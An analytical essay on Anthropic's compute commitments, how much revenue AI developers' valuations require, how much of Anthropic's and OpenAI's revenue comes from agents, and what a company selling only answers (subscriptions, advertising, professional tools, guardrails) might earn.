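A compute commitment is a signed promise to buy or lease computing capacity in future years, so it binds a company in a way that shareholders' hopes for revenue do not. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in its filing of 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

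Most of this is recent. Purchase commitments, which exclude leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026).

The terms vary considerably across the contracts with four large suppliers. The figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

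| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud services) | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach; it must pay any shortfall below the minimum | Sean; Zinner |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach; it must pay any shortfall below the minimum | Sean; Zinner |
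| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Only after a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver | Sean; Zinner |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 | Zinner |

Chip and data center leases make up much of the remainder. Parekh counts about $161 billion of five-year leases for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic gets through the chip designer Broadcom. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports another $125.2 billion in rent over five years for data centers that outside partners will equip and run for Anthropic. Deutscher also lists a deal with Oracle worth more than $100 billion. Dina reports that Broadcom agreed to absorb losses on one $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults, which suggests that the banks funding the lease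 did not want to rely on Anthropic's future revenue alone.

About three quarters of the $895.4 billion in AI commitments in Anthropic's 2 November filing appears to be firm. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, or 24%, was subject to termination rights held by Anthropic or its suppliers, or to conditions such as a supplier finding financing.

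The firm share may be smaller, because the SpaceX contract does not seem to fit these figures. Only $4.3 billion of the next 12 months' payments are in the conditional group. But at full capacity SpaceX would charge about $3.1 billion a month, or over $9 billion for July to September 2027 alone, and Anthropic could leave the contract before then. Either the overall total or the conditional group must omit the later part of the SpaceX contract.

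### Why reports gave different totals

Anthropic left the table of commitments blank in its first prospectus, published on 26 October, so journalists added up the contracts described elsewhere in the document. Their totals varied widely because they included different things. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reached $630 billion from seven service agreements and equipment leases, and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of it, about $441 billion. Parekh added up commitments partner by partner and got about $800 billion. Forlini's upper figure of $567 billion omitted many of the leases but included up to $150 billion for chips that Google and others are due to deliver between 2028 and 2031.

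Anthropic leaves that last item out of its total because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and when. By November it estimated that such open-ended agreements would cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. Some contracts also grew between filings. Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion in October to $121.3 billion a week later. The $900.9 billion figure is the best one to use because it comes from Anthropic's completed table, but it isn't a strict minimum and doesn't cover everything the company expects to spend.

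### How much revenue the contracts need

The contracts require much less revenue than the share price does. After the $70.7 billion due in the first year, Anthropic owes about $381 billion over the next three and a quarter years, or roughly $117 billion a year. Its other costs, excluding the donation charge, were running at about $22 billion a year in the third quarter. Revenue of about $140 billion a year would cover both, and that is less than twice Anthropic's present run rate. This is a low estimate because other costs will surely grow.

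A healthier business would need more revenue. To keep computing between 48% and 58% of revenue, as it was in the last two reported quarters, a developer with commitments of $117 billion a year would need about $200 billion to $245 billion. The lower end is close to Anthropic's own projection for 2028, and the whole range is well below the $387 billion that shareholders need by 2031. A developer could therefore meet its contracts and still badly disappoint its shareholders. This difference matters for whether the contracts oblige it to sell agents.

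Anthropic also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, Nolan reports, and its IPO and private placement then brought in roughly $120 billion more. Together these would cover more than half of everything due by the end of 2030 if Anthropic had no further revenue and no other costs.

The danger is that Anthropic has committed to its suppliers for longer than its customers have committed to it. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, just over 1% of what Anthropic has since promised its suppliers. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with minimum payments, but it would need far more of these deals to close the gap.

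Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much it will sell. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means it expects to do better about nine times in ten. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic signed most of its present commitments afterward.

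A company without agents might not need compute contracts this large. Anthropic says its agentic products use more computing than its other products, according to EconoTimes. Each step an agent takes runs the model again. Giving up agents would therefore reduce costs as well as revenue, but a developer that had already signed contracts would still owe the minimum payments.

### The industry as a whole

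Several analysts have estimated the revenue needed to repay AI investment. In 2024 David Cahn of Sequoia Capital started with the chip designer Nvidia's expected yearly sales of $150 billion. He doubled that figure to include the buildings, power and other equipment around the chips, then doubled it again to allow the companies using those data centers a 50% gross margin, which gave $600 billion in required revenue. In 2025 the consulting firm Bain estimated that meeting demand for computing in 2030 would take about $500 billion of investment a year. Bain calculated that cloud companies would need about $2 trillion in yearly revenue to sustain that investment, and it expected the industry to fall $800 billion short. Also in 2025, J.P. Morgan estimated that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion in revenue a year, indefinitely.

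These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Cahn estimated how much one year's spending on chips would have to earn. Bain estimated the revenue that could support continued construction in 2030, and J.P. Morgan calculated a permanent return on several years of investment. All three estimates predate Anthropic's contracts and the 2026 valuations.

The share prices of November 2026 require revenue of $387 billion from Anthropic and $322 billion from OpenAI. The total, $709 billion, is more than J.P. Morgan thought the whole industry would need. Applying Cahn's second doubling to Anthropic's commitments of $117 billion a year gives another revenue target of $234 billion a year, close to the upper end of the range that its recent computing costs imply.

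On the same assumptions, SpaceX's valuation of about $1.8 trillion requires roughly $464 billion in revenue, but part of that would come from rockets and satellites, and part from Anthropic's payments for computing. Money that customers pay Anthropic can therefore be counted again as SpaceX's revenue, so adding the companies' required revenues together overstates how much customers would need to spend.

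### Could ordinary software supply it?

Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. Anthropic's required revenue is about a quarter of that, and Anthropic and OpenAI's combined required revenue is nearly half. Search advertising is a smaller market. Google, which handles most of the world's searches outside China, earned $198 billion from search advertising and related services in 2024. If OpenAI took over a business of that size, it would still be more than $120 billion short of its required revenue.

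Software budgets will probably grow, so AI developers wouldn't have to take all their revenue from existing software sellers. If budgets grew 10% a year, they would reach about $2.4 trillion by 2031, an increase of roughly $900 billion. Anthropic could meet its requirement by winning a little over 40% of that increase. That would be an extraordinary success, but large companies have dominated new software markets before. Anthropic and OpenAI together would need more than three quarters of the increase, leaving less than a quarter for Microsoft, Google and every other software company.

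The claim that present prices require more revenue than ordinary software could bring in is therefore weak for either company alone but much stronger for the industry. Subscriptions and advertising could supply some of the revenue, and investors may be wrong about one of the companies. But if investors are right about both, and their rivals also do well, much of the revenue must come from budgets that do not pay for software today.

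## How much of today's revenue comes from agents?

Investors who expect agents to supply that money have a better case if agents already bring in much of AI developers' revenue. The published figures only partly show whether they do. Anthropic breaks down its revenue by how customers pay and OpenAI by type of customer, and neither breakdown shows how much comes from AI that takes actions rather than answering questions.

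### Anthropic's revenue by product

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from usage charges and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, according to Sacra's company profile of Anthropic (2026). Usage charges depend on how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model reads and writes. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. The price per token is the same whether the model answers a shopper's question or rewrites a program overnight.

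Many customers reach Claude through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets developers build the model into their own software. Some build agents, while others build chatbots or have Claude sort documents in bulk. Anthropic also hosts agents for developers, but the hosting fee is only $0.08 for each hour an agent is active, or about $700 for one that runs all year. Most of the revenue from a busy agent therefore comes from charges for tokens, as it does with a chatbot.

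Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a run rate of $2.5 billion in February, when the company's total passed $14 billion, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*. That is about 18% of the total. PitchBook (2026) gives the same $2.5 billion and puts Claude Code's share of the business market for AI coding at 54%. AI Tool Briefing adds that by spring Claude Code made up 50% to 60% of Anthropic's run rate, but it doesn't identify the reports behind that claim.

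Claude Cowork is roughly the equivalent of Claude Code for office work. It reads files, moves between applications and carries out multi-step tasks. Anthropic released a preview in January and says Cowork was adopted faster than Claude Code was at the same age, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Claude Code reached a $1 billion run rate about nine months after its own preview. If Cowork's revenue has kept up with its adoption, its run rate passed $1 billion around October, little more than 1% of Anthropic's total. Its contribution will soon be harder to measure, because Anthropic began merging Cowork with ordinary chat in September.

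Subscription plans include agents as well as chat, so subscription revenue doesn't come only from people who want answers. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison calculates what a month of his own coding-agent use would have cost at API prices. The total was $2,180, but he paid $200 for two subscriptions, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's revenue by product

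Businesses and consumers each supplied about half of OpenAI's $10 billion in third-quarter revenue, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. Business revenue had doubled since the second quarter, and consumer revenue had grown 20%. Those growth rates imply second-quarter revenue of $2.5 billion from businesses and $4.2 billion from consumers. The total matches the $6.7 billion OpenAI earned that quarter, so the split seems sound.

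Nearly 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, about 8.5% of its weekly users. If nearly all of them are consumers, they pay an average of $16 to $18 a month. That is less than a $20 plan, so people who pay $100 or more for heavy agent use must be a small minority. Advertising had reached a run rate of $1 billion by the end of August, about 2% of OpenAI's total, and it depends on people reading answers. Anthropic has no advertising business, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

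OpenAI also sells personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and buy things. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had launched them in September for its more expensive plans and had just opened them to $20 subscribers. They launched too late to account for much of third-quarter revenue.

The business half of OpenAI's revenue, where agents matter most, includes the API, the coding agent Codex, and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks. 孙 reports that OpenAI moved resources into Codex and dropped its video app. But demand for image models also lifted API sales, so some of this revenue comes from models that make pictures on request rather than from agents.

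| Revenue line | Reported size | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic usage charges, including the API | $26.3 billion in nine months | Unknown | Sacra |
| Anthropic subscriptions | $6.9 billion in nine months | Unknown, since plans combine answers and agents | Sacra |
| Claude Code, part of both lines above | $2.5 billion run rate, February 2026 | Supervised tool or autonomous agent, depending on settings | AI Tool Briefing |
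| Claude Cowork, part of the same lines | – | Mostly autonomous agent | Rijo |
| ChatGPT subscriptions | a little under half of OpenAI's revenue | Mostly answers | 孙 |
| ChatGPT advertising | $1 billion run rate, August 2026 | Answers | 孙 |
| OpenAI's API, Codex and ChatGPT Work | about half of OpenAI's revenue | Unknown, with a large agent component | 孙 |
| Dots, part of ChatGPT subscriptions | – | Autonomous agent | Fortune |

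### A lower and an upper bound

A low estimate of agents' share of Anthropic's revenue is 18%, which was Claude Code's share in February. A high estimate is about 90%, which includes all usage charges and half of subscription revenue. For OpenAI, the low estimate is 9%, which is Claude Code's 18% applied to business revenue, half of OpenAI's total. The high estimate is 67%, which includes all business revenue and a third of consumer revenue. The fractions of subscription and consumer revenue are guesses, and so is applying Anthropic's figure to OpenAI.

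| Company | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, run rate $81 billion | 18%, or $15 billion | 90%, or $73 billion |
| OpenAI, run rate $50 billion | 9%, or $5 billion | 67%, or $33 billion |
| Both | 15%, or $19 billion | 81%, or $106 billion |

Even 18% may be too high for a strict minimum, because a programmer can make Claude Code ask before each step. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Counting only those sessions would cut the low estimate to between 4% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue. But the share of sessions is a poor measure of the share of revenue, because an agent that works alone for an hour uses far more tokens than one that waits for approval every minute.

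Agents' true share of Anthropic's revenue is probably well above half. Anthropic's total run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, so its non-agent revenue could not have been higher than that. If non-agent revenue had then grown 20% a quarter, like OpenAI's consumer business, it would have reached about $17 billion by October, and agents would account for roughly 80% of the total. For agents to make up less than half, non-agent revenue would have had to grow to about four and a half times $9 billion in ten months. That could have happened if businesses put Claude into many chatbots, but the reported figures contain no evidence of it.

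The share of OpenAI's revenue that comes from agents is harder to guess. Half of its revenue comes from consumers, mostly for chat, so agents could bring in most of the total only if they brought in nearly all of the business revenue.

### Do coding agents explain Anthropic's faster growth?

Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. By October it was $81 billion. Evans (2026) puts the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at $30 billion at the end of 2025, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI. In the months that followed, Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold and OpenAI's grew about 2.4-fold.

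The timing fits coding agents well. Evans writes that agentic coding had not started working at the end of 2025, and *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) credits Claude Code with Anthropic's lead. The few available product figures suggest a smaller role. Anthropic announced in February that Claude Code's run rate had more than doubled since the start of the year, so it had added at least $1.25 billion while the company's total rose by $5 billion. Claude Code therefore directly supplied perhaps a quarter of the growth in those weeks. Counting coding tools that other companies build on Claude would raise that share, and so would any later acceleration.

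Changes in existing customers' spending provide better evidence. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, which means that customers from a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold. Companies rarely hire nine times as many people in a year, so these customers must have been using Claude far more heavily or in many more places. Giving more employees chat accounts is unlikely to explain the increase. Sacra reports that customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the past year paid Anthropic a total of $26.1 billion, while companies pay less than $75 a month on average for each business user who does not write code. It would take 29 million such users to produce $26.1 billion, or about sixty firms the size of Deloitte, which has made Claude available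 to 470,000 employees.

Agents and a focus on business customers are overlapping explanations for Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, because agents are much of what those businesses buy. Rolfes told Morningstar that customers were deploying more agents, which took more steps and used more tokens per task. Businesses supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. If that share held in the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $13.6 billion from businesses, against $5 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI earned more from consumers, so Anthropic's entire lead came from business sales.

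Neither explanation accounts for the third quarter, when Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% and OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Both companies had been selling coding agents since the spring of 2025. Mowshowitz says Anthropic slowed partly because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Because all three changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

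Customers move quickly to better models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Small differences in quality matter more for agents, because errors build up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it finishes a 50-step task 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes only 36% of the time. A company running thousands of agents would notice that one-point difference in per-step accuracy, though a chatbot user might not.

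Some of the gap in size exists because the companies count partner sales differently. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's run-rate figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion partly for this reason. If accounting explained the whole $20 billion drop, Anthropic's lead would be $11 billion instead of $31 billion when both companies' sales are counted the same way. The difference in growth would remain, because the choice of counting method does not produce ninefold growth if a company uses the same method throughout.

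Coding agents probably explain most of the surge in business spending, but they don't explain which company got it. Anthropic won most of that spending while programmers preferred its models, and OpenAI began catching up when its models improved and its prices fell.

### Agent revenue that replaces nobody's wages

Revenue from agents differs from revenue from replacing labor. An agent may do mostly work that no one was paid to do before, such as checking code for security holes every night when a person used to check it twice a year. A chatbot that isn't an agent can also replace labor. For example, a publisher may paste chapters into one instead of paying a translator.

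*AI Valuations Are Racing Ahead of Customer Value*, a partly machine-written news brief, reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has a run rate of $1 billion. It also reports that Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, says the company does not sell Devin as a replacement for people. Devin does work that programmers dislike, such as updating old software or moving it to a new system. Companies often put off such work for years, and in those cases Devin does work that no one was doing. But some companies pay contractors to do it, and those contractors can lose the work however Cognition describes Devin. Wu also has a commercial reason to be tactful, since the engineers who would choose Devin are the people it might replace.

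Rijo reports that Anthropic's prospectus similarly calls its agents "Virtual Collaborators" that work alongside people, although the market the company reportedly planned to describe to investors consisted of those people's wages.

Agents can also create work. Scott reports that Blacksmith, a company that helps programmers test code, grew from 700 to more than 5,000 customers in under a year because AI was producing code faster than teams could check it.

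### Do buyers pay from software budgets or payroll?

Most of the available evidence suggests that companies pay for AI out of their software budgets. In 2024 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed executives at large companies and found that they were moving AI spending from one-off innovation funds to permanent software budgets. A few companies paid for it out of savings on staff, mostly in customer service. When the firm surveyed 100 chief information officers a year later, innovation funds supplied 7% of spending on language models, down from 25%. The rest came from central technology budgets and individual business units. This evidence leaves some doubt because a business unit may pay for salaries and software out of the same budget, and because Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies.

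Spending in 2026 has outgrown those budgets. Uber had used up its entire 2026 budget by the time Evans wrote in June, and he describes finance chiefs unpleasantly surprised by their Claude Code bills. Some organizations have cut back because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. A finance chief who was replacing salaries with AI would have planned for a larger bill, so the surprise suggests that these companies were paying for agents on top of their staff.

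Prices also look more like software prices than wages. AI for a business user who does not write code costs less than $900 a year, about 1% of a $90,000 salary. AI Tool Briefing puts API spending at large customers much higher, at $500 to $2,000 per engineer each month, or $6,000 to $24,000 a year. That is 3% to 12% of the cost of an engineer whose employer spends $200,000 a year on them. The employer can justify the expense without dismissing anyone if the engineer gets correspondingly more done. It could also recover the money by hiring slightly fewer engineers next year, and its AI bill would be the same in both cases.

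### What usage and employment studies have found

Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index compared a million conversations in its chat product with a million exchanges through its API. Users handed over a whole task, which Anthropic calls "automation", in 77% of the API exchanges and about half of the chats. Asking Claude to translate a page and accepting the result counts as automation, so the 77% doesn't measure lost wages or the use of autonomous agents.

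OpenAI's consumer revenue seems to have little to do with replacing paid labor. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified more than a million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. By June 2025, about 73% of messages were unrelated to work. People mostly asked for information or advice (49%) or for a finished piece of writing, code or other output (40%). The study left out business accounts and the API, and it predates the rapid growth of agents in 2026.

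Employment studies from 2025 reach different results. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. AI users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the study found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest US payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

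A general slump in technology hiring does not fully explain the American result, because the researchers compared jobs within the same companies. But their data end in mid-2025, before agents worked well. If AI caused the decline, it did so mostly through tools that answered questions and drafted code for a person to use, so replacing labor would not require much autonomy.

The Danish data are older still. They run through 2024, when Anthropic's run rate had only just reached $1 billion, so the study could only have found the effects of a small amount of AI spending. That spending is still small next to payrolls. If all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined $131 billion run rate came from AI that replaced workers at a fifth of what they had cost, the lost wages would be about $655 billion a year, or 1.1% of the world's total wages. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in national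 employment figures, especially if employers made it by leaving vacancies unfilled.

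## What could a company selling only answers earn?

A company without agents could sell subscriptions, advertising beside its answers, specialist answers for professionals, and guardrails for other companies' agents. The table shows estimated yearly revenue from each around 2031 for a company with an audience like ChatGPT's, assuming its products can look things up but not take actions.

| Source of revenue | Low | Middle | High |
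|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions: weekly users × share who pay × monthly price × 12 | 1 billion × 5% × $8 × 12 = $4.8 billion | 2 billion × 10% × $10 × 12 = $24 billion | 2.75 billion × 11% × $17 × 12 = $62 billion |
| Advertising: people who see ads × yearly revenue from each | 1 billion × $2 = $2 billion | 1.8 billion × $12 = $22 billion | 1.7 billion × $60 = $102 billion |
| Professional answers: professionals × share who pay × yearly price | 15 million × 5% × $500 = $0.4 billion | 15 million × 20% × $2,000 = $6 billion | 15 million × 40% × $5,000 = $30 billion |
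| Guardrails: world spending on agents × share screened by an outside guardrail × fee × company's share of the market | $100 billion × 10% × 1% × 25% = $0.03 billion | $500 billion × 30% × 4% × 30% = $1.8 billion | $1 trillion × 60% × 10% × 50% = $30 billion |
| Total | about $7 billion | about $54 billion | about $224 billion |

The middle total is slightly more than OpenAI's current run rate and about a sixth of the $322 billion that its proposed $1.25 trillion valuation requires. The high total is also below $322 billion, and it depends on success in all four businesses.

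### Subscriptions

The number of people who pay for a chatbot has grown faster than skeptics expected. In October 2025, Deutsche Bank analysts thought OpenAI might be struggling to recruit subscribers (Fortune, 2025). It had 20 million then, about 2% of its weekly users. By December 2026 it had more than 100 million, about 8% of its 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The newer count and the estimates in the table include accounts that employers buy for their staff. Employers were already paying for more than 9 million of these in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026, *Scaling AI for everyone*), so the number of consumers who pay has grown a little less than the difference between the two counts.

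Price is harder to predict. OpenAI expected subscribers to its $20 Plus plan to fall by 80% to about 9 million, according to a forecast from the start of 2026 that The Information obtained. It expected 112 million people to subscribe to Go, a plan with ads that costs $8 a month in the United States and around $5 in countries such as India. That mix would bring in roughly $9 to $10 per subscriber each month. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue implies $16 to $18, so either far fewer people have moved to the cheaper plan than OpenAI expected, or they have not moved yet.

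The middle case assumes that they do move, and allows for subscribers who pay partly for the coding and personal agents in their plans and would pay less without them. The high case keeps today's average price and assumes OpenAI reaches the numbers it hopes for in 2030, which are 2.75 billion weekly users and, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M* (2026), 306 million consumer subscribers.

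### Advertising

Search advertising revenue is a sensible ceiling for what ads beside answers could earn, because people now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to type into Google. Google earned $294.69 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Projects Steep Advertising Growth, Targeting $100 Billion by 2030*, and about $225 billion of that came from search. Chatbot users often describe exactly what they want, which makes it easier to match ads to them, but only about 2% of messages in the ChatGPT usage study by Chatterji and colleagues concerned products to buy.

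OpenAI has told investors to expect advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company began testing ads in early 2026 and announced an annualized run rate of $1 billion on 31 August in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in early December that the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Friar cautioned that the $3 billion figure extrapolates from one peak shopping day, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026).

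Adding up monthly revenue at those run rates gives roughly $1 billion of actual advertising revenue in 2026, less than half of what OpenAI projected. That is still very fast growth for a new advertising business. Google took 14 years to go from about $1.5 billion of revenue in 2003 to $95 billion of advertising revenue in 2017, and OpenAI expects similar growth in four years. *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (Battelle, 2026) finds that OpenAI's growth resembles Google's early years only if you are somewhat loose with the historical facts.

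It is also unclear whether the ads work. Days before the August announcement, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Tens of thousands of advertisers had signed up by then, but many may have been spending trial budgets.

The estimates in the table depend mostly on ad revenue per user. OpenAI expected $3.50 per user in 2026, $12 in 2027 and nearly $60 in 2030, about what Meta earns now, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030* (2026). At $60 per user, earning $102 billion would require showing ads to about 1.7 billion people. The low case is OpenAI's current $2 billion run rate, which is less than $2 per weekly user. The middle case reaches the 2027 target of $12 per user four years late. The high case matches OpenAI's 2030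 forecast and would equal 45% of Google's search advertising revenue in 2025.

The high cases for advertising and subscriptions also conflict, because OpenAI planned to build its advertising audience partly by moving Plus subscribers to the cheaper plan. It is therefore unlikely to both earn $60 a year per viewer from advertisers and keep an average subscription price of $17 a month. A company that earned the full $102 billion from ads would probably collect less from subscribers than the table shows.

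Advertising also creates a safety problem, even for a company that sells no agents. A company can show an ad next to an answer without changing the answer, and OpenAI has published principles for keeping the two apart. But a company would earn more if its answers kept people chatting or nudged them toward a purchase. Training a model for those results would mean training it to influence people, which Bengio's Scientist AI design avoids.

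### Answers for doctors, lawyers and bankers

Professionals already pay billions of dollars for answers. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, earned $2.9 billion from legal customers in 2024. The legal business of RELX, which owns LexisNexis, earned about $2.4 billion. Wolters Kluwer's health division, which sells the medical reference UpToDate, earned about $1.7 billion. Bloomberg rents out roughly 325,000 financial terminals at around $30,000 each a year, for a total of about $10 billion, although customers also use the terminals to trade and send messages. These four businesses together bring in about $17 billion a year.

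Medicine and law suit a company without agents. Doctors have to sign prescriptions and lawyers have to sign court filings, so they take the final action whatever the software can do. They also care a lot about errors, so a company could charge more here than in a consumer app for a system that gave reliable probabilities, as Scientist AI is meant to.

AI companies in this market have grown quickly from very little. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' clinical questions, had yearly revenue of about $100 million by early 2026. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, passed a $100 million run rate in August 2025. Neither is a perfect example of a company selling only answers, because OpenEvidence is free to doctors and earns its money from advertisers, and Harvey also sells tools that carry out multi-step legal work. Harvey builds on models from several developers, so a developer that reaches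 lawyers through Harvey earns only a fee for its model.

The table uses a rough count of about 15 million doctors, lawyers and finance professionals in rich countries. In the middle case, one in five of them pays one company $2,000 a year, far less than a Bloomberg terminal costs and much more than ChatGPT Plus. The high case of $30 billion is almost twice what the four established businesses earn now. A developer could earn that much only if professionals spent a lot more on answers than they do today, or if it took most of the incumbents' customers.

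### Guardrails

Bengio's nonprofit LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for agents such as those built on Claude or Gemini, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists and has no sales yet, so the price of such a product is mostly guesswork.

The research firm Gartner put world spending on information security at $213 billion in 2025, about 4% of all spending on information technology. At the same ratio, businesses would spend about $4 on guardrails for every $100 they spent on agents, which is the fee in the middle case.

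The cost of running a guardrail also affects its price. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described filters that screen Claude's conversations for help with weapons. The first version added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, and a version from early 2026 added about 1%. Screening an agent's actions for every kind of harm is harder and may cost more. But a guardrail that adds 1% to the agent's computing is hard to sell for 10% of the agent's price, since the agent's developer can build one and include it for free. Meta and OpenAI have already released safety classifiers that anyone can download.

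An independent seller's one good argument is that a developer has a conflict of interest when it judges its own agents. Banks hire outside auditors partly for this reason, but mostly because the law requires it. The high case, in which outside guardrails screen 60% of all agent spending, probably needs a similar law.

A guardrail business earns money only while other companies sell agents. If governments banned autonomous agents, or every developer followed Bengio's advice and stopped building them, its revenue would fall to zero. Guardrail revenue could therefore help fund one non-agentic developer in an industry full of agents, but it is not evidence that the whole industry could do without agents. A company that sold guardrails would also have a commercial reason to want more agents in use.

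### What it costs to answer

Answering questions takes much less computing than running agents. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) reports that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents about fifteen times as many. The gap per customer is even larger, because agents can run for hours while nobody types.

Chatterji and colleagues counted 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 110 messages per user each month. If the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 for each message, a message would cost 1.4 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 and $20 per million tokens. The average user's messages would then cost about $1.55 a month. Large customers reportedly spend $500 to $2,000 a month for each engineer who uses AI, which is more than 300 times as much.

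Even $1.55 per user a month is too much for a free service. For the 2 billion users in the middle case, it adds up to about $37 billion a year, more than two thirds of the $54 billion in revenue. The real cost would be lower, because list prices include the seller's profit and a company would give most free users a smaller model. Still, an answer company with that many free users depends on computing getting cheaper.

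It would also have to pay to develop new models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic apparently spent about 40% of its revenue on computing for this, a yearly rate of about $13 billion. That would take about a quarter of the middle estimate. A developer with Anthropic's compute contracts would be much worse off, since those average about $117 billion a year through 2030, more than twice the middle estimate.

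### Will answers become a cheap commodity?

The main objection to these estimates is that nobody will pay much for answers once good ones are nearly free. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *AI Is Getting Cheaper Faster Than Any Other Transformative Technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

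A seller could in theory hold its price and keep the savings, but open-weight models make that difficult. Anyone can download and run these models, so many hosting companies can compete to sell the same one. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December, and it was well received in its first few days, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

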